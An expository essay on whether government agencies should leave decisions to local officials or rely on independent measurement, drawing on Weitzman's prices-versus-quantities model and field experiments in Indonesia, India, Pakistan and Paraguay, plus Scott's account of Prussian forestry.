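A country that grants patents needs a patent office, and most countries also have pollution regulators, welfare offices and agencies that buy supplies for the government. These bodies work inside a market economy, so the failures of whole-economy planning aren't direct evidence against them. But they all have to act on facts that other people know better. A regulator doesn't know what it costs a smelter to clean its smoke, and a welfare office may not know which family has just lost its income.

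Hayek's argument suggests leaving as many decisions as possible to the person on the spot. Lippmann's suggests having somebody independent measure the facts, so that whoever decides can see them. Governments have tried both, and in a few cases researchers assigned offices or villages to one method or the other by lottery.

### Setting a price or ordering a quantity

In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked how a central body should control the supply of a single good, such as clean air. It can order firms to produce a certain amount, or set a price and let them choose the amount. If the centre knew everything, it could get the same result either way, so the choice matters only because the centre lacks knowledge. Weitzman described this problem in Hayek's terms and cited Hayek's 1945 essay. Even the engineers closest to production cannot say beforehand what the cheapest method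 will be, and the centre knows less than they do.

Suppose a regulator wants the tin smelter to capture sulphur from its smoke. The regulator expects the best amount to be 10,000 tonnes a year, because at that level capturing one more tonne would cost £20 and spare the farmers downwind £20 of damage. For each further thousand tonnes, the cost of capturing another tonne rises by £2. However, the cost of each tonne is equally likely to be £2 higher or £2 lower than the regulator expects, and only the smelter will find out which. The regulator can order the smelter to capture 10,000 tonnes, or pay it £20 for each tonne it captures.

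Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of the price is

s²(B'' + C'') / (2C''²)

Here s² is the variance of the uncertainty about marginal cost, which in the example is 4, the square of £2. C'' is the slope of marginal cost, which is 2. B'' is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative because each further tonne captured does less good than the one before. If B'' is −1, the advantage is 4 × 1 / 8 = 0.5. If B'' is −3, it is 4 × (−1) / 8 = −0.5. With sulphur measured in thousands of tonnes, the price is better by £500 a year in the first case and worse by £500 in the second.

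To see why the answer changes, suppose costs turn out £2 a tonne higher than expected. The smelter still captures 10,000 tonnes under the order, but under the price it stops at 9,000, where the cost of capturing another tonne reaches £20. The best amount is between the two.

| Slope of marginal benefit | Best amount (tonnes) | Captured at the price | Captured under the order | Loss with the price | Loss with the order |
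|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9,333 | 9,000 | 10,000 | £167 | £667 |
| −3 | 9,600 | 9,000 | 10,000 | £900 | £400 |

If costs turn out £2 lower, the smelter captures too much sulphur at the fixed price instead of too little, and the losses are the same. A fixed price makes the smelter act as if every tonne of sulphur did £20 of damage. That is nearly right when damage per tonne changes slowly, so it makes sense to let the smelter clean less when cleaning is expensive. When damage per tonne rises steeply, the smelter cleans far too little because it doesn't pay for the extra harm. The price is better whenever marginal cost is steeper than marginal benefit. The size of the uncertainty affects only how much the choice matters.

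Weitzman gave the example of a rescue that needs a certain number of aeroplane flights. Ordering airlines to supply them is inefficient, because some can spare aircraft more cheaply than others, but offering a price might bring too few flights and end in disaster. Relying on prices is similarly risky for specialised ball bearings, because a shortage leaves machines and workers idle all along the production line. He thought prices suited food crops better because the crops go almost directly to consumers.

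The case for a price gets stronger when there are many firms whose costs vary independently. For n such firms, with the same total cost curve as before, the advantage becomes

s²B'' / (2nC''²) + s² / (2C'')

With B'' at −3, a single smelter gives −0.5 again, but two give +0.25 and ten give +0.85. One smelter's bad luck partly offsets another's good luck, so the total amount captured varies less. Under a price, whichever smelter can capture sulphur more cheaply also captures more of it, without the regulator having to know which one that is. If all the smelters use the same equipment and their costs rise together, this advantage disappears.

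The result for many firms supports Hayek, but Weitzman did not think prices were generally better. He argued that a centre needs the same information to set the right price as to set the right quantity, and he called the smaller number of messages "a pretty thin reed" on which to rest a case for prices. He also noted that private companies rarely run their departments by setting internal prices, so the price system "does not itself pass the market test" within companies.

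In Weitzman's model, each firm knows its own costs best, but only the regulator can know the benefits. The regulator can therefore leave the costs to the person on the spot, as Hayek would want, but it still needs somebody to measure the damage. It also has to know roughly how steep the marginal cost and marginal benefit curves are, and Weitzman showed that uncertainty about how strongly firms respond to a price favours setting a fixed quantity.

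### Who is poor in an Indonesian village

Welfare offices in poor countries often cannot check incomes, because most people work without payslips. They can look at what a family owns or ask its neighbours. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared these methods by assigning them at random to 640 Indonesian neighbourhoods, which had an average of 54 households each. The government gave about $3, a little more than a labourer's daily wage, to a fixed number of households in each neighbourhood, and the assigned method determined which households received it.

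In one third of the neighbourhoods, officials went from door to door recording 49 things, such as the material of the walls, whether the family had a motorbike and how much schooling the head of the household had. A formula used these to predict how much the household spent per person. On average, it explained about half of the variation in spending. In another third, villagers from a little under half of all households came to a meeting, where a facilitator hung a string across the room and held up cards with the households' names in random order. The villagers discussed who was better off and placed each card between "poorest" and "most well-off". The remaining neighbourhoods used a hybrid, in which villagers made the ranking and officials then applied the formula to the households near the bottom.

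The researchers had surveyed household spending beforehand. Judged against a poverty line of about $2 a day, adjusted for local prices, the formula misclassified 30 per cent of households and the villagers misclassified 33 per cent. Most of the villagers' extra mistakes involved families close to the line, and the villagers did at least as well as the formula at finding the very poorest. Under either method, about half of the poor households got nothing. In a simulation with larger monthly payments, the formula reduced the poverty rate from 33.9 to 31.5 per cent and the villagers' ranking reduced it to 32.0 per cent, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

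Villagers were much happier with their own ranking. Where they did the ranking, the comment boxes contained about 60 per cent fewer complaints, and about 94 per cent of neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate, compared with 57 per cent where officials used the formula. The meetings also cost less, even after counting the villagers' time.

Village leaders do not appear to have steered the money to their relatives. Alatas and colleagues tested this by restricting half of the meetings to a few local leaders, who made no more mistakes than villagers did in the open meetings. In the open meetings, leaders and their relatives were less likely to receive the money than under the formula. Tiredness seems to have mattered more. The meetings lasted an hour and forty minutes on average, and villagers seem to have judged the first households better than the last, though the estimate is imprecise.

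The villagers also had a different idea of poverty. They counted a widow as poorer than another household that spent the same amount, and a large family as better off than a small one with the same spending per person, perhaps because people who live together share some costs. Their rankings came closer than the formula's to how people described their own situation. The villagers' rankings also contained information about spending that the 49 items missed, so the villagers did have local knowledge.

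By the government's definition of poverty, the experiment slightly favours Lippmann's measurement over Hayek's person on the spot. But that definition is the most disputable part of the comparison, as the household budget was in Lippmann's imaginary steel dispute. If poverty means what the neighbours think it means, the villagers did better. The hybrid made about as many mistakes as the villagers and was less popular, so combining measurement with local knowledge does not guarantee the advantages of both.

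The payment was small and came only once. Leaders would have more reason to cheat if the payments were monthly, and might learn how over time. The meetings decided only which households got the money, since the government had already fixed how many in each place would receive it.

People who need money sometimes know most about their own need. *Targeting the poor*, a later evaluation with the same title by Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, also tested a system in which people applied for themselves. This system reached poorer people than the formula did and cost less to run. The effort of applying may put off people who don't need the money, but it can also exclude someone too ill to apply, whose neighbours might have correctly ranked her among the poorest.

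### Inspectors who choose where to go

The state pollution regulator in Gujarat, in western India, has too few inspectors to visit every factory often. It can let inspectors choose which factories to visit or make them follow a rule. Inspectors who choose can spare a friend or threaten a plant until it pays a bribe, which is a reason to prefer a rule.

*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment, run with the regulator, that tested what a rule would do. According to J-PAL's account of the same title, a lottery split 960 heavily polluting plants into a treatment group of 481 and a comparison group of 479. The regulator had to assign extra inspections at random within the treatment group, which got about twice as many inspections as the comparison group, but compliance rose only slightly.

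Most random visits go to plants where there is little to find. Suppose 50 of 1,000 plants are extreme polluters. A hundred random visits would find about five of them. When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it visited half of them less than once a year and those it expected to be the dirtiest up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a visit the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as a random one.

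The inspectors' judgement was much better than a lottery, which favours the person on the spot over a rule that treats every plant alike. But the threefold figure comes from a model fitted to the experiment, which did not compare the two kinds of extra visits directly. The same research found that the regulator knew little about how much each plant polluted and that better monitoring would reduce emissions, so the inspectors could have done better still with good measurements.

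Another experiment in Gujarat tested how to get such measurements. Plants there had to choose and pay private auditors to check their pollution. An auditor who reported a violation might lose the customer, and the readings tended to fall just below the legal limit, as the English ambulance times had fallen just under eight minutes. The researchers assigned auditors to some plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, while independent agencies checked their work. *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2019) reports that the new system improved reporting and reduced pollution.

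The audit reform was a very close test of Lippmann's rule that investigators should not depend on the people they investigate. Auditors needed the same skill with the same instruments under the old and new systems. The reform mainly changed who chose them, who paid them and whether anyone checked their work. Inspectors can also use their discretion better when they have accurate readings, so the two Gujarat experiments don't conflict.

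### Buying paper in Punjab

Purchasing officers in Punjab, Pakistan, buy ordinary goods such as stationery for schools, clinics and government offices. An officer might know which shop was cheap that week, but he could not simply buy there, because officials under the province's accountant general had to approve the papers before anyone paid the bill. These monitors were supposed to prevent corruption, but they could also hold up a purchase for months, and a shopkeeper who expects to wait for his money will charge more.

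*The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts. One group got more autonomy, including cash to spend without prior approval and a fixed list of documents monitors could demand. A second group could earn bonuses for getting good value, a third got both, and a fourth carried on as before.

Autonomy alone reduced prices by about 9 per cent without lowering quality. The saving was larger where monitors had tended to delay approvals until the end of the financial year. Bonuses had little effect on average but worked where monitors were prompt. An officer can't respond to a bonus if the monitor is delaying his approvals, and extra autonomy helps him little if the monitor already approves purchases promptly.

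Of the four main experiments, this one most clearly supports Hayek's argument for leaving decisions to the person on the spot. The officers probably already knew how to buy more cheaply, but an extra layer of control had kept them from using that knowledge. The result also weakens the assumption that only the lowest officials need monitoring, since the people monitoring them caused some of the waste.

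Even so, nobody could have discovered the saving without careful measurement. The researchers had to record the details of each item, because a cheaper pen may be a worse pen. Lippmann proposed shared measures of this kind for offices that bought lumber separately. The comparison worked here because the goods were standard. Comparing prices afterwards would be much harder if the officers were commissioning a bridge.

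The experiment was also too short to show whether giving officers more freedom would change who wants the job. VoxDev's *Autonomy* says it might attract dishonest people, and suggests rigorous audits after purchases instead of elaborate checks beforehand. Such audits leave officers free to act on what they know at the time, but can't recover money they have already stolen and spent.

### What supervisors in Paraguay knew

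Paraguay's agriculture ministry employs advisers who visit small farmers. Its head office can't see whether they are in the field or at home, so it introduced mobile phones that recorded their location. In *Information Technology and Government Decentralization*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2021) used the introduction of the phones to test whether local supervisors knew something about their staff that the ministry didn't. Before a lottery decided who got the phones, the researchers asked supervisors which advisers should have them first. They could then compare the phones' effect on the chosen advisers' work with their effect on everyone else's.

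The phones raised the share of farmers who had received a visit in the past week by about six percentage points, an increase of roughly a fifth. The effect was larger for the advisers whom the supervisors had put first. So the supervisors had useful knowledge about who would respond to monitoring, and they used it in their choices.

The value of that knowledge depends on how many phones there are. Suppose a supervisor has ten advisers (all figures are invented). Five of them would each make four more visits a month if they had a phone, and the other five would each make one more. With five phones, a lottery would add 12.5 visits a month on average, while a supervisor who knows her staff could add 20. With ten phones, everyone gets one, adding 25 visits regardless of what the supervisor knows.

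The ministry may also be able to learn what the supervisor knows. For example, if the advisers who have the farthest to travel respond most to having a phone, head office could use its own records to decide who should get one. Dal Bó and colleagues found that the benefit of leaving the choice to supervisors depended heavily on the scale of the programme and on how well the ministry could use its information.

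The experiment therefore favours the person on the spot while phones are scarce and the ministry knows little, but not necessarily later. The phones also support the case for measurement, since recording where people were made them work differently. But the researchers counted visits, which are useful to a farmer only if the advice is good. An adviser whose superiors track locations may make five short visits instead of one long one to a farmer with a sick herd.

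### The Prussian forest

In these experiments, people could see within a few years whether the method had worked. James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998) opens with a case whose results took about a century to appear. In the late eighteenth century, officials in Prussia and Saxony wanted a steady income from the state's forests. Foresters measured sample plots, calculated how much timber a standard tree of each size and age contained, and used tables to estimate what a whole forest would yield.

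Then they began to make the forests fit the tables, clearing the old mix of trees and undergrowth and planting straight rows of same-age trees of a single species, often Norway spruce. Officials could count these trees easily, and inexperienced workers could fell them by following simple instructions. Nearby villagers had used the old forest for firewood, grazing, fodder and medicines. The tables included none of these, and the villagers lost much of what the forest had provided.

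The first planting did very well, but the second often grew badly, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30 per cent. The first spruces had lived off rich soil that the old forest had built up over centuries, and a single species did not renew it. Storms and pests also do more damage where every tree is the same kind and age. Later foresters tried to put back some of what their predecessors had removed by setting up nesting boxes for birds and introducing ant colonies.

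Scott expressly refused to draw Hayek's conclusion from this case, although it seems to support Hayek. Officials had a good figure for timber, acted on it, and destroyed things that nobody had counted. But Scott argued that large-scale capitalism also makes the world uniform, with the difference that "for capitalists, simplification must pay". The Prussian plantations were profitable for the length of a human life. A private owner who sold only timber would have had the same reason to plant spruce, and he would not have learned about the risk to the soil from any price.

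A follower of Hayek could reply that private owners would have tried different mixtures of trees, so fewer forests would have failed in the same way. That is a good argument if the owners do make different choices. If they all read the same textbook and sell to the same sawmills, they may all plant spruce. Scott objects to anyone, official or owner, who has the power to remake a place around one measure and doesn't depend on the other things the place provides.

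The villagers had only some of the missing knowledge. They knew what the undergrowth was good for, but it isn't clear that anybody in 1780 could have predicted how a second crop of spruce would grow. To allow for this kind of ignorance, Scott advised planners to take small steps, prefer changes they could undo, and expect surprises. If the foresters had left every third hill as it was, they would have had seeds for replanting the plantations and something to compare them with.

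### When to move authority, and which way

Two papers apply Hayek's argument to other decisions. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that legislators cannot gather the local, changing knowledge needed to write good special laws for AI, and should mostly rely on general law about harm, contract and fraud. Gogoll (2026), in *The Ethical Knowledge Gap*, describes software companies in which a programmer knows that the system keeps data for 72 hours after a user deletes it, a manager knows who the users are, and no equivalent of a price brings the two facts together.

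Gogoll also cites a rule from the economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling. When knowledge is hard to pass on, the people who have it should have authority, but somebody then has to control how they use that authority. In the simplest economic models of delegation, this becomes a comparison between two errors.

Suppose half of the families in a district need £80 a week and the other half need £120 (all figures are invented). The central office can't tell which families need more, so it pays everyone £100 and is wrong by £20 each time. A local officer knows what each family needs, but she likes to be popular and gives everyone £15 too much. If harm is measured by the square of the error, it is 400 per family for the central office and 225 for the officer, so she should decide. If she gave everyone £25 too much, the harm would be 625, and the central office should decide.

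Better measurement can strengthen the case for either the central office or the local officer, depending on what is measured. A survey of families that cut the central office's error from £20 to £10 would reduce its figure to 100, which is a reason to take the decision away from the officer who overpays by £15. But if the central office still had no survey, an audit that cut the generous officer's overpayment from £25 to £10 would be a reason to let her decide. The Indonesian formula is an example of measuring families, while auditing the purchasing officers in Punjab after they had spent the money would be an example of measuring officers' conduct.

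A government designing a real office would have to consider, among other things the comparison leaves out, how quickly facts change. A purchasing officer's knowledge of this week's cheapest shop is useless by the time three people have approved the purchase, so he has to make the decision himself. A family's house changes slowly enough that a survey stays useful for a year or two, but the survey will miss a family whose breadwinner fell ill last month. An office could use the formula for the ordinary list and give villagers a few places to add such families. Alatas and colleagues suggested trying something like this because the villagers had seemed better at finding the very poor.

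Another consideration is who suffers from a mistake. If a school buys bad paper, the school suffers and will probably notice. If the smelter saves money by releasing more sulphur, the farmers downwind suffer. The smelter knows its own costs better than the centre does, but that is no reason to let it decide how much sulphur the farmers should put up with. The centre should then set the total, or the price of adding to it, even if it knows nothing about smelting. It can still let the smelters work out among themselves who cuts back. Weitzman mentions a proposal by the Canadian economist J. H. Dales for a market in pollution rights, in which the government fixes the number of rights and firms trade them.

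Authority should also stay closer to the centre when local people could gain from misusing it without being found out. The Indonesian villagers were judging people they lived among, in an open meeting, with three dollars at stake, whereas an inspector meets a factory owner alone. Independent readings from the factory make the inspector's discretion less dangerous. Without them, it may be better to send him to more plants at random, even if that gives up some of the advantages of his discretion. In either case, a regulator could keep a small share of visits random, to find unsuspected polluters and to check whether inspectors choose plants better than chance would.

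People who depend on a local decision also need some recourse. A poor widow whom the village head dislikes can't switch to another welfare office, but she could be given a right of appeal to an outside body. Like Lippmann's judge, that body would need to look into only her case, so it would not have to know more than the village about everyone in it.

Finally, it is reasonable to let many people try things when people can see and undo the resulting mistakes. Where damage takes decades to appear or can't be repaired, as in the forest, it is risky for either a ministry or an owner to apply one method everywhere. The centre can require some places to keep using different methods, without knowing beforehand which will prove right, and it can pay for records that run longer than anybody's career.
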